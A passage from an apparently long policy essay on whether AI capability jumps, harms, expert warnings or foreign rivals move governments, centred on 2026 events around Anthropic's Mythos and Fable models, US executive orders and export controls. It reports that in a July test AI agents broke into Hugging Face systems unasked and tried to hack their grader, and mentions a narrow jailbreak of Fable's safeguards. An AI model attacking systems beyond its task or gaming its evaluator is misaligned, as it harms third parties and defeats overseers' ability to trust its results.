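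The reasons officials gave don't show whether ChatGPT's capability or its visibility moved them. Nearly all of them said that AI was moving fast and could do both good and harm, which someone could learn from a chatbot, a newspaper or a scientist. Older policy work also contributed. Ambrose (2023), writing for the American Physical Society, says the new chatbots set off a "frenzy" in Congress after years of quieter talk about AI. One of Ambrose's examples, a July bill to give researchers access to computing power, followed the recommendations of a task force that Congress had ordered before ChatGPT. Schumer had called for more AI investment to compete with China as early as 2019.

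### What would show that capability alone matters?

The events of 2023 are good evidence that governments respond to capability that many people can see, but much weaker evidence of how they respond to capability that only specialists can see. GPT-4's release doesn't separate the two effects, even though it brought a large gain in capability and only a modest one in access, with OpenAI at first offering it mainly to paying subscribers. ChatGPT had already made AI news by then, and nobody can tell how governments would have reacted to GPT-4 without that.

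A better test would be a model that a company shows to officials but keeps from the public. If officials then imposed new rules mainly because of what the model could do, while news coverage stayed flat, capability would have moved policy without public visibility. The American chip controls of October 2022 come fairly close, but they were also a response to China and covered computing power in general rather than any model's abilities.

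Researchers could also compare the two explanations directly, using a list of releases chosen in advance. If hearings and rules followed large gains in capability even when few people could try the model, that would support the view that capability alone moves policymakers, whereas if they followed new users and news coverage regardless of the gain, visibility would be the main influence. Few releases have been on ChatGPT's scale, so the study would need to include several countries and many smaller releases.

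## Can a capability jump move a government that opposes AI regulation?

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that only selected organisations could use. The announcement came close to testing whether a capability jump can drive policy without mass use, which ChatGPT's release could not test. It was also a hard test, because the US government had spent the previous year removing AI rules.

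President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. The order had required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government. Trump counted it among Biden's most "radical practices", according to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026). Trump's later orders that year extended this approach to other Biden-era measures and to state AI laws, and the December order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

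### What Mythos could do, and who saw it

In March 2026, *Fortune* reported that Anthropic was testing a model called Mythos, and shares in cybersecurity firms fell (Insurance Journal, 2026). On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase access to a preview of Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic worried Mythos could make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year. Willison (2026) agreed with restricting access.

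About 50 organisations had access at first. By 2 June they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

Senior officials reacted quickly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the leaders of large financial firms. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, raised the idea of approving AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes both events and reports that federal agencies scrambled to get access to Mythos. But officials seem to have become alarmed before they had a plan. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency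 Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that as late as 10 June, agency technology leaders were complaining that the White House had given them no clear direction on using the model.

### The executive order of 2 June

The White House planned to issue an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, at a ceremony with technology executives. Trump cancelled the signing at the last minute, saying the order could hurt American competitiveness. He signed a revised version on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

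The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It then gives officials 60 days to set up a review process with three parts:

- Agencies develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
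- Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".
- Developers and officials choose those trusted partners together.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI chief, had pushed for this language, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Sacks also got the review period shortened (a leaked earlier draft had allowed 90 days) and kept the review voluntary when others in the administration wanted it mandatory.

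Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called the order a fundamental shift. CSIS thought worries about Mythos had barely changed the administration's approach, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test their models before release. Judging by the order's text alone, CSIS has the better argument. The order placed no new duties on developers and extended a practice that had developed over several years, as the elapsed-time view would predict. But before the order, the government had no official test for deciding when a model was dangerous. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order ruled out an "FDA for AI" while building the structure that one would need.

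### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released two new models on 9 June. Mythos 5 went mostly to vetted organisations. Anybody could use Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities but more safeguards, and passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company switched off both models for everyone. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) called this the most significant US government intervention in an AI company's operations so far.

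Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get round their safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others. It says the government then gave only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, and researchers at Amazon, one of its own partners, had identified the risk.

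The order's legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to nearly all foreigners. It is also doubtful that offering a model over the internet counts as exporting it, because users receive its answers, not the model itself. The department could reply that a rival can copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on enough of those answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order.

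Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have put model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, on the export-control list. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025. A year later, the administration had to improvise a restriction with a weaker legal basis, partly because it had removed rules it didn't expect to need.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, he allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). Around 100 organisations regained access. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised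 to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns.

### Is the framework voluntary?

OpenAI also limited the release of its next model, though without a formal order. On 26 June the company launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested the limited launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

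The technology policy specialist Adam Conner (2026) argues that these events amount to a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October. He makes the case at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created a licensing system, Conner writes, but the government now decides what standard a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. A company that receives a "request" from the government knows what happened to Anthropic. According to Bove, Politico reported that the administration had asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. That request probably came before the order of 12 June, in which case the government compelled Anthropic only after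 asking it to act voluntarily.

A think tank on the right has made the same complaint as Trump's opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June order as an involuntary approval system in disguise and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

The main reply is that the order "expressly forbids" a licensing system, as Sacks wrote in a passage quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). OpenAI agreed to the delay. The export controls used a different legal power, lasted 18 days and ended with a statement that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

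Sacks's reading of the order is too strong. Section 3(c) says only that this part of the order doesn't authorise licensing. It doesn't stop the Commerce Department from demanding a licence under export law, which the department did ten days later. For 18 days Anthropic needed a licence to let foreigners use two of its models. Conner's description therefore fits June and July better than "voluntary" does. We can be less sure that it describes a lasting system, because the evidence comes from two companies over a few weeks. A good test would be whether a company can ignore the framework and release a covered model without penalty.

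### What the government has disclosed

The administration finished the framework around 1 August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) says the government had described the framework only in general terms and had not named the participating companies or the framework's legal basis. Two weeks later the government released 132 pages of records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says these revealed the framework only "very partly".

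On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list of withheld records, which total 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from 24 May, which the government cited as its record of the framework's legal authority. The other 28 are messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September. They identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

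The contents of those messages are secret, but their dates show that officials began clearing partners five weeks before the framework was final and were still doing so in mid-September. This supports Conner's claim that approval had become a regular practice, though it doesn't show whether any company was free to refuse.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because published cyber tests could help attackers or let developers train models to pass them. But developers need to know whether the rules cover their models. Tech Policy Press proposes keeping the tests classified while publishing a computing or capability threshold.

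### Was it really Mythos?

The administration was already fighting Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and in March the Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Adam Thierer, of the libertarian R Street Institute, saw the export controls as part of that fight. In R Street's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he says the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic", and that its plan to vet advanced models was "not voluntary at all". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly suggests that Fable did not seriously frighten officials.

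Thierer's explanation accounts for several odd features of the order, which applied to one company, came days after the launch, and relied on evidence that Anthropic says would also have counted against its competitors' models. The explanation doesn't require a capability jump, so it is a real alternative to the view that a jump prompted the order.

Later events count partly against this explanation. Thierer was speaking on 15 June, before the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A government mainly trying to ruin Anthropic would have little reason to delay its closest competitor, or to lift the controls after 18 days. The feud also can't explain the executive order, which covered every developer and which the White House had drafted by May. The feud probably made officials quicker to punish Anthropic and less willing to believe its assurances, but they would have had far less reason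 to restrict a model that was no better at finding software flaws than earlier ones. Thierer's worry about "politically unfavored actors" still holds, because officials could abuse a power that they can use in secret against one company, even if their first use of it was sincere.

Banks and infrastructure operators also had a stake. The order puts the Treasury in charge of an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and promises help to community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities. But Bessent and Powell called the bankers in, so the warning seems to have come from officials at least as much as from banks. Banks also wanted access to Mythos to protect themselves, which isn't the same as wanting a rule on its release. Their concern came from what Mythos could do, so it is better treated as one way the capability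 jump affected policy than as a separate cause.

Competition with China was a reason both to restrict AI models and to avoid restricting them. The letter of 12 June relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence, and officials could reasonably fear Chinese use of the models. Yet concern about competitiveness led Trump to cancel the first version of the executive order. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and give Chinese companies a victory. The rivalry was just as strong in 2025, when it was an argument for removing rules, so it can't easily explain why policy reversed in the spring of 2026.

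Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the June order was not a reversal, because it continued Trump's preference for governing through broad personal discretion and bypassing ordinary rules. This convincingly explains the form of the response, since an administration with different habits might have published its framework or asked Congress for a law. It explains the timing less well, because Trump had the same habits throughout 2025 and did not use them to hold back a model.

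Public opinion is an even weaker explanation. CSIS notes that Americans overwhelmingly want federal AI regulation, and congressional elections were due in November, but the administration had resisted that pressure for more than a year.

The evidence therefore suggests that Mythos was the main cause of the executive order and a necessary part of the explanation for the export controls. If Anthropic had kept Mythos secret, another model might soon have had the same effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Cyber, which had similar abilities, shortly after Mythos.

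### Mythos and ChatGPT compared

| | ChatGPT | Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Use in the first two months | Perhaps 100 million people a month | About 50 organisations |
| Branch of the US government that led | Congress and the White House | The White House and the Commerce Department |
| Time to a presidential order on AI | 11 months | 8 weeks |
| Time to a new federal duty on a developer | 11 months | Just over 9 weeks |
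| Early response | Hearings, bills and voluntary commitments | A voluntary framework and a licence requirement for two models |
| Openness | Mostly public | Mostly secret |

The response to Mythos was faster and stricter than the response to ChatGPT, even though the government was more hostile to regulation and Mythos had a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. This was partly because the kind of capability mattered. Security agencies already had the staff and powers to deal with the one worry Mythos raised, whereas no single agency was responsible for the dozens raised by ChatGPT, such as homework, jobs and misinformation. Software companies could also confirm each flaw Mythos found, which made the danger easier to believe than a prediction.

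The intervening years helped too. By 2026 the Commerce Department had been using export controls on AI chips for more than three years, and its testing centre already had agreements with the leading developers. In the worked example's terms, the gap between AI's problems and AI policy had been growing since before ChatGPT. Mythos made part of that gap visible to people who could act without a vote in Congress. If a model with the same abilities had appeared in 2022, officials might have been just as alarmed but had fewer tools for responding.

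The executive order did not depend on mass adoption, because the White House drafted and signed it while the public had no access to Mythos. But officials may have responded to publicity as well as to the model's capability. News coverage began before the official announcement, investors reacted, and Anthropic promoted its warning heavily.

Public access did matter in June 2026, because it increased the risk that officials saw. They already believed that Mythos was dangerous, and Fable's release made similar abilities available to what Anthropic called "hundreds of millions of people", with safeguards the officials didn't trust. In 2023, public access had instead helped to persuade politicians that AI was important.

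A capability that only officials and specialists can see may therefore be enough to make an executive act if it already has legal powers it can stretch. A legislature is harder to move this way because it needs a majority. Members of Congress responded to the June events with bills, including the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems. But the restrictions companies faced that summer came from a letter to one developer and a request to another.

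## Do harms, expert warnings and foreign rivals move policy as much?

Fake sexual images have led to more AI laws in American states than fear of the most powerful models has. Those laws mostly followed harm to particular people, often teenagers, from tools that had been available for some time. If such harms, expert warnings or foreign competitors can influence governments as much as ChatGPT and Mythos did, capability jumps matter less than the events of 2023 and 2026 suggest.

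### Deepfakes

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which software had put famous actresses' faces on other women's bodies. From July 2019, Virginia's law against sharing sexual images without consent also covered "falsely created" ones, a change that required adding only a few words. That autumn, California gave victims a right to sue.

By 2024 the states had 36 laws on intimate deepfakes and 20 on election deepfakes, according to Stanford HAI, which used a tracker from the nonprofit Public Citizen. Both numbers are probably running totals, since one of Stanford's counts also puts the number of states with election deepfake laws at 20. The numbers are rough, since Stanford counts 30 states with laws on intimate deepfakes but names only two without any.

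The later laws did stem from a gain in capability, but the gain was in what ordinary people could do cheaply. From 2022, free image generators and "nudify" apps let anyone make a convincing fake from a single photograph. In October 2023, boys at schools in New Jersey and Texas shared fake nude pictures of their classmates, and in January 2024, fakes of the singer Taylor Swift drew tens of millions of views. The growing use of these tools explains the timing of the laws better than any single release does.

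One of the Texas victims, Elliston Berry, was 14. Her family's appeal to Senator Ted Cruz led to the Take It Down Act, which Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House didn't vote on it before the session ended. Melania Trump then campaigned for a new version, the House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Since May 2026, websites have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

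The law came 19 months after the Texas case and more than seven years after the first deepfakes. Members of Congress had been introducing bills against deepfakes since 2018. Neither the original jump in capability nor years of warning alone produced a federal ban.

The quickest response to a deepfake relied on an existing law. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. Eighteen days after the calls, the Federal Communications Commission announced that a 1991 law on robocalls already covered AI-generated voices. The commission had begun studying the question the previous November, so it had done most of the preparation before the calls went out.

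### Chatbots and teenage suicides

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide.

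California's SB 243 came almost directly from the first case. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced it three months after the Florida lawsuit, Setzer's mother campaigned for it, and Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025. The law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a child, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The Raine case became public during the bill's last weeks in the legislature, so it may have helped the bill pass, but it can't have prompted it.

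Utah's HB 452, signed in March 2025, also followed Setzer's death, but the link is weaker. The law requires chatbots offered as mental health support to disclose that they are AI, and it stops companies from selling what users tell the chatbots about their health. It grew largely out of work by an AI office that Utah set up in 2024, which chose mental health as its first subject. Utah is therefore a fair example of the elapsed-time view, because an office studied a subject and a statute followed within a year, though the office was created after ChatGPT's release.

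Congress has been slower. The GUARD Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would restrict AI companions for children and create criminal penalties for some sexually explicit chatbots. The CHATBOT Act, from Cruz and the Democratic senator Brian Schatz in April 2026, would require "family accounts" for children under 13, with parental consent and the safest settings on by default. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* reports that the bill's drafters were trying to keep courts from striking it down on free speech grounds, as they have many state laws on children's online safety. In mid-September 2026, NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* still listed the GUARD Act as a proposal.

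These laws depended on an advance in AI, because earlier chatbots couldn't have held a teenager's attention for months. But the harm determined when legislators acted. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, before ChatGPT, and they acted only after the first death and lawsuit.

### Are narrow harms easier to legislate on?

The record so far suggests that harms do move policy. Congress had enacted hardly any other limits on AI when it passed the Take It Down Act almost unanimously. Trump signed it four months after revoking Biden's AI order. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, he told officials not to propose overriding state rules on child safety.

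This is probably because legislators can meet the victims, don't need to understand how a model works, and can often extend an old law. Another likely reason is that the rules cost the largest companies fairly little. Google and Meta supported the Take It Down Act, whereas much of the industry fought SB 1047.

India had much more trouble with a general rule. In February 2024 Google's chatbot gave an unflattering answer to a question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Within weeks the government responded by telling companies across the industry to get its approval before launching untested AI models. It dropped the approval requirement less than a month later, after a backlash from entrepreneurs and investors, according to Stanford HAI.

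Cost to the industry may therefore matter more than how narrow the harm is. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, a bill prompted by the same kind of harm. AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless companies could show that the chatbots were unlikely to cause certain harms. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) notes that a bill on children's internet safety has stalled repeatedly in Congress despite support from both parties.

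Constitutional law matters too, because sexual and political deepfakes use much the same technology but political speech has much stronger protection. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked one of California's election deepfake laws two weeks after Newsom signed it, partly because its definition of a harmful depiction was vague.

General rules on powerful models do sometimes pass, as SB 53 did. California enacted two more in 2026, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). SB 813 sets up independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Both bills date from early 2025. Legislators may have introduced far more bills on deepfakes than on frontier models, so a proper comparison would need the share of each kind that became law, which nobody seems to have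 calculated.

### The warnings of July and September 2026

Experts were warning about AI before any of these laws existed, but until 2026 their warnings led to little in Washington beyond hearings and voluntary promises. The 2023 letters did not lead to the new legal duties for American developers that the signatories wanted. In the summer and autumn of 2026, people inside the AI companies tried again, more bluntly and in far greater numbers.

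The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace that work.

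ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described the letter as urging the government to slow AI down, but the signatories asked only for the means to do so. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories may have had the regulatory climate in mind. The government had recently forced Anthropic's two best models offline and delayed GPT-5.6, so in this case officials restricted frontier models before the experts published their warning.

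Also that July, during a test at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. The agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them. This is probably the best candidate so far for a warning shot, an AI event short of catastrophe that persuades people that a larger danger is real.

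Congress did not react strongly until September. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after four months, giving up his shares. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone before 2030. Several current employees publicly agreed. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

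Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. But a senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

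Amodei published his own call for a slowdown that weekend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
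- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*.

### What Washington did with them

As Kingdon would expect, the warnings most helped people who already had proposals. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for testing AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran promoted a bill requiring a human-operated "kill switch", and Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte promoted the Frontier Act, a broader bill they had proposed earlier in the year. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, says the warnings had "breathed new life" into such bills.

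Klobuchar, Cruz and Senate Republican leader John Thune were negotiating a new safety bill. LaCasse cites a Semafor report that Coxon's resignation was the main motive, and that people close to the talks saw the bill as the only realistic chance of a safety law before the November elections.

The politicians who controlled the timetable did not want to restrict AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress should not "smother American innovation". Two days later he said the companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, but that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Trump wrote on 14 September that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX", and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had promised to do nothing to hinder AI.

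The political calendar gave both parties a reason to delay. When Coxon's warning spread, the House had only four working days left before the elections, and it then left for a six-week recess without acting on the general safety bills. Many Democrats were content to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber from January and could then write their own law. They were already discussing a special AI committee with the power to compel testimony. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press.

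White House policy shifted slightly. On 29 September, fifteen days after the "HOAX" post, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". Its terms, all voluntary, include internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the deal as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

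Trump and Xi had also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But in early October The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down wider cooperation.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government would be able to block risky training, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. David Sacks, who had helped keep the June framework voluntary, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit.

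People who want stricter rules share some of that suspicion. Karpf, who thinks the industry should not regulate itself, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down. Coxon was harder to dismiss this way because he had given up money to speak. That may be one reason a single resignation seems to have alarmed Congress more than 1,171 signatures had, although Congress was also away for most of August.

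### Did the warnings matter by themselves?

We can't tell from the autumn of 2026 how far warnings alone move policy, because the people giving them were reacting to events. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown that agents could cause damage nobody intended. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who signed the July letter, had tested the capabilities of AI models for three years and still described the recent pace of progress as "a shock". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also traced the push for a slowdown to that summer's leaps in capability.

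Some legislators responded more to the attack than to the predictions. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger, and Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI. An attack is also easier to investigate than a forecast such as a 10% chance of extinction, which no committee can verify. Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about what had happened at Hugging Face.

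Still, the order of events suggests that the warnings mattered too. The attack was public by late July, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an investigation of it on 26 August, but the rush of demands in Congress came only after Coxon's post. Faster progress and the attack probably made the warning believable, and the warning probably gave politicians a reason to care about an incident in which nobody had been hurt.

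The September warnings produced no binding federal rule in the following three months. This is weak evidence that warnings can't produce one, because members of Congress spent much of that time campaigning, and even ChatGPT's release took more than three months to lead to one. California's two new laws can't be credited to the September warnings, because the legislature had finished its session at the end of August.

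### AlphaGo and the race to catch up

Foreign competition was Johnson's reason for refusing to slow AI down. Earlier jumps in capability abroad mostly led governments to promote AI too.

AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in a match that ended in Seoul on 15 March 2016. Two days later South Korea's government announced a five-year fund of 1 trillion won (about $860 million) for AI research. *Nature* called it a response to the AlphaGo "shock". Officials had reportedly already been preparing an investment, which would explain how they could announce one so quickly.

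China's response took longer and was far larger. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China. That July the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for China to match the leading AI nations by 2020 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into spending heavily on science in the late 1950s. Professors who had advised the Chinese government made the same comparison to the *New York Times* in 2017.

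Chinese planning began before either match, so this story is too simple. In July 2015 the State Council named AI as one of eleven priorities in its "Internet Plus" programme for modernising the economy. Several ministries published a three-year AI plan under that programme in May 2016, ten weeks after the Seoul match, which was hardly enough time to agree on such a document from scratch. The White House's AI reports of October 2016 were another foreign prompt, and analysts noticed similarities between them and China's 2017 plan.

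AlphaGo probably raised AI in China from one priority among eleven to a national goal of its own, and may have brought the country's AI plan forward. China would probably have had an AI plan without it. The plan also called for AI laws and ethical standards by 2025, but its main purpose was growth. The same matches led to no comparable programme in the United States, where they were a victory for an American-owned company. The capability jump was the same in both countries, so their responses must have differed because of who had made it and who felt left behind.

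### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step, on 20 January 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had published the model R1 was built on in December and said the final training run had cost under $6 million, but few politicians had noticed. A week after R1's release, DeepSeek's free app was the most downloaded in Apple's American store, and Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Trump called it a "wake-up call". As with ChatGPT, politicians reacted when the public could see the capability, though this time investors' reaction also played a part.

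Some of the American response restricted AI. Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices 11 days after R1's release, and other states followed. Hawley introduced a bill that would have cut off nearly all AI trade and research with China. In April the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export controls. Officials had been considering that step since the Biden administration, so DeepSeek may only have hastened it. In July the government agreed to allow the sales again.

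The rest of the response, which promoted AI, lasted longer. Trump's July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*, called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more American models that anyone could download, as they could DeepSeek's. Companies had cited DeepSeek throughout the spring to argue for lighter rules. But DeepSeek did not start the shift towards promotion. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day R1 came out and ordered the new plan three days later, before the market panic.

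A foreign capability jump therefore tends to strengthen whatever a government already wants to do. The Trump administration wanted fewer rules, and a foreign jump gave it a new argument for cutting them. Chinese regulators wanted control over online content, and they responded to ChatGPT, a foreign jump from their perspective, with new restrictions. Rivalry can also lead to binding rules without any particular jump, as it did with the American chip controls of October 2022.

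### How the triggers compare

The times in the table are counted from the event usually credited with prompting each response, which isn't always when the process began. The fastest responses came from officials who already had the authority to act or a prepared plan, whether the trigger was a fake phone call, a Go match or a foreign app. Laws took about a year or longer, even when almost nobody opposed them.

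| Trigger | Speed | Highest level reached | Direction | Was a capability jump behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Biden calls, 2024 | 18 days | Binding ruling under an old law | Restriction | Partly: cheap voice cloning |
| Sexual deepfakes in schools, 2023 | 19 months to a federal law | Binding rules, state and federal | Restriction | Partly: older tools became easy to use |
| Lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, 2024 | 12 months to California's SB 243 | Binding rules in states, proposals in Congress | Restriction | Partly: chatbots good enough to confide in |
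| Warnings from AI company staff, September 2026 | Days to new demands in Congress, 3 weeks to the accord | Proposals and voluntary promises, so far | Mild restriction | Yes, along with the Hugging Face attack |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | 2 days in South Korea, 16 months in China | Funding and a national plan | Promotion | Yes, but planning had begun earlier |
| DeepSeek's R1, 2025 | 11 days to a state ban, 11 weeks to a chip licence rule | Binding rules, one of them soon relaxed | Both | Yes |
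| ChatGPT, 2022 | 11 months to a federal duty on developers | Binding rules, later revoked | Mostly restriction in the US at first | Yes, with mass use |
| Mythos, 2026 | 8 weeks to an executive order, 9 to a licence rule | Binding rule for 18 days | Restriction | Yes, with little public access at first |

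## Do bursts of attention produce lasting rules?

The best-known products of the 2023 burst have fared very differently. The EU's AI Act is law, although the EU has postponed its largest part. President Biden's executive order lasted less than 15 months. California's governor vetoed a strict bill on frontier models and signed a milder one a year later. The international summits on AI safety continue under other names, and so do the institutes that Britain and the United States set up alongside them.

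One explanation is that years of quiet work provide drafts, staff and legal powers, and a shock then creates the urgency to use them, much as in Kingdon's account of policy windows. This explanation fits some of the cases well and others badly.

### The EU AI Act

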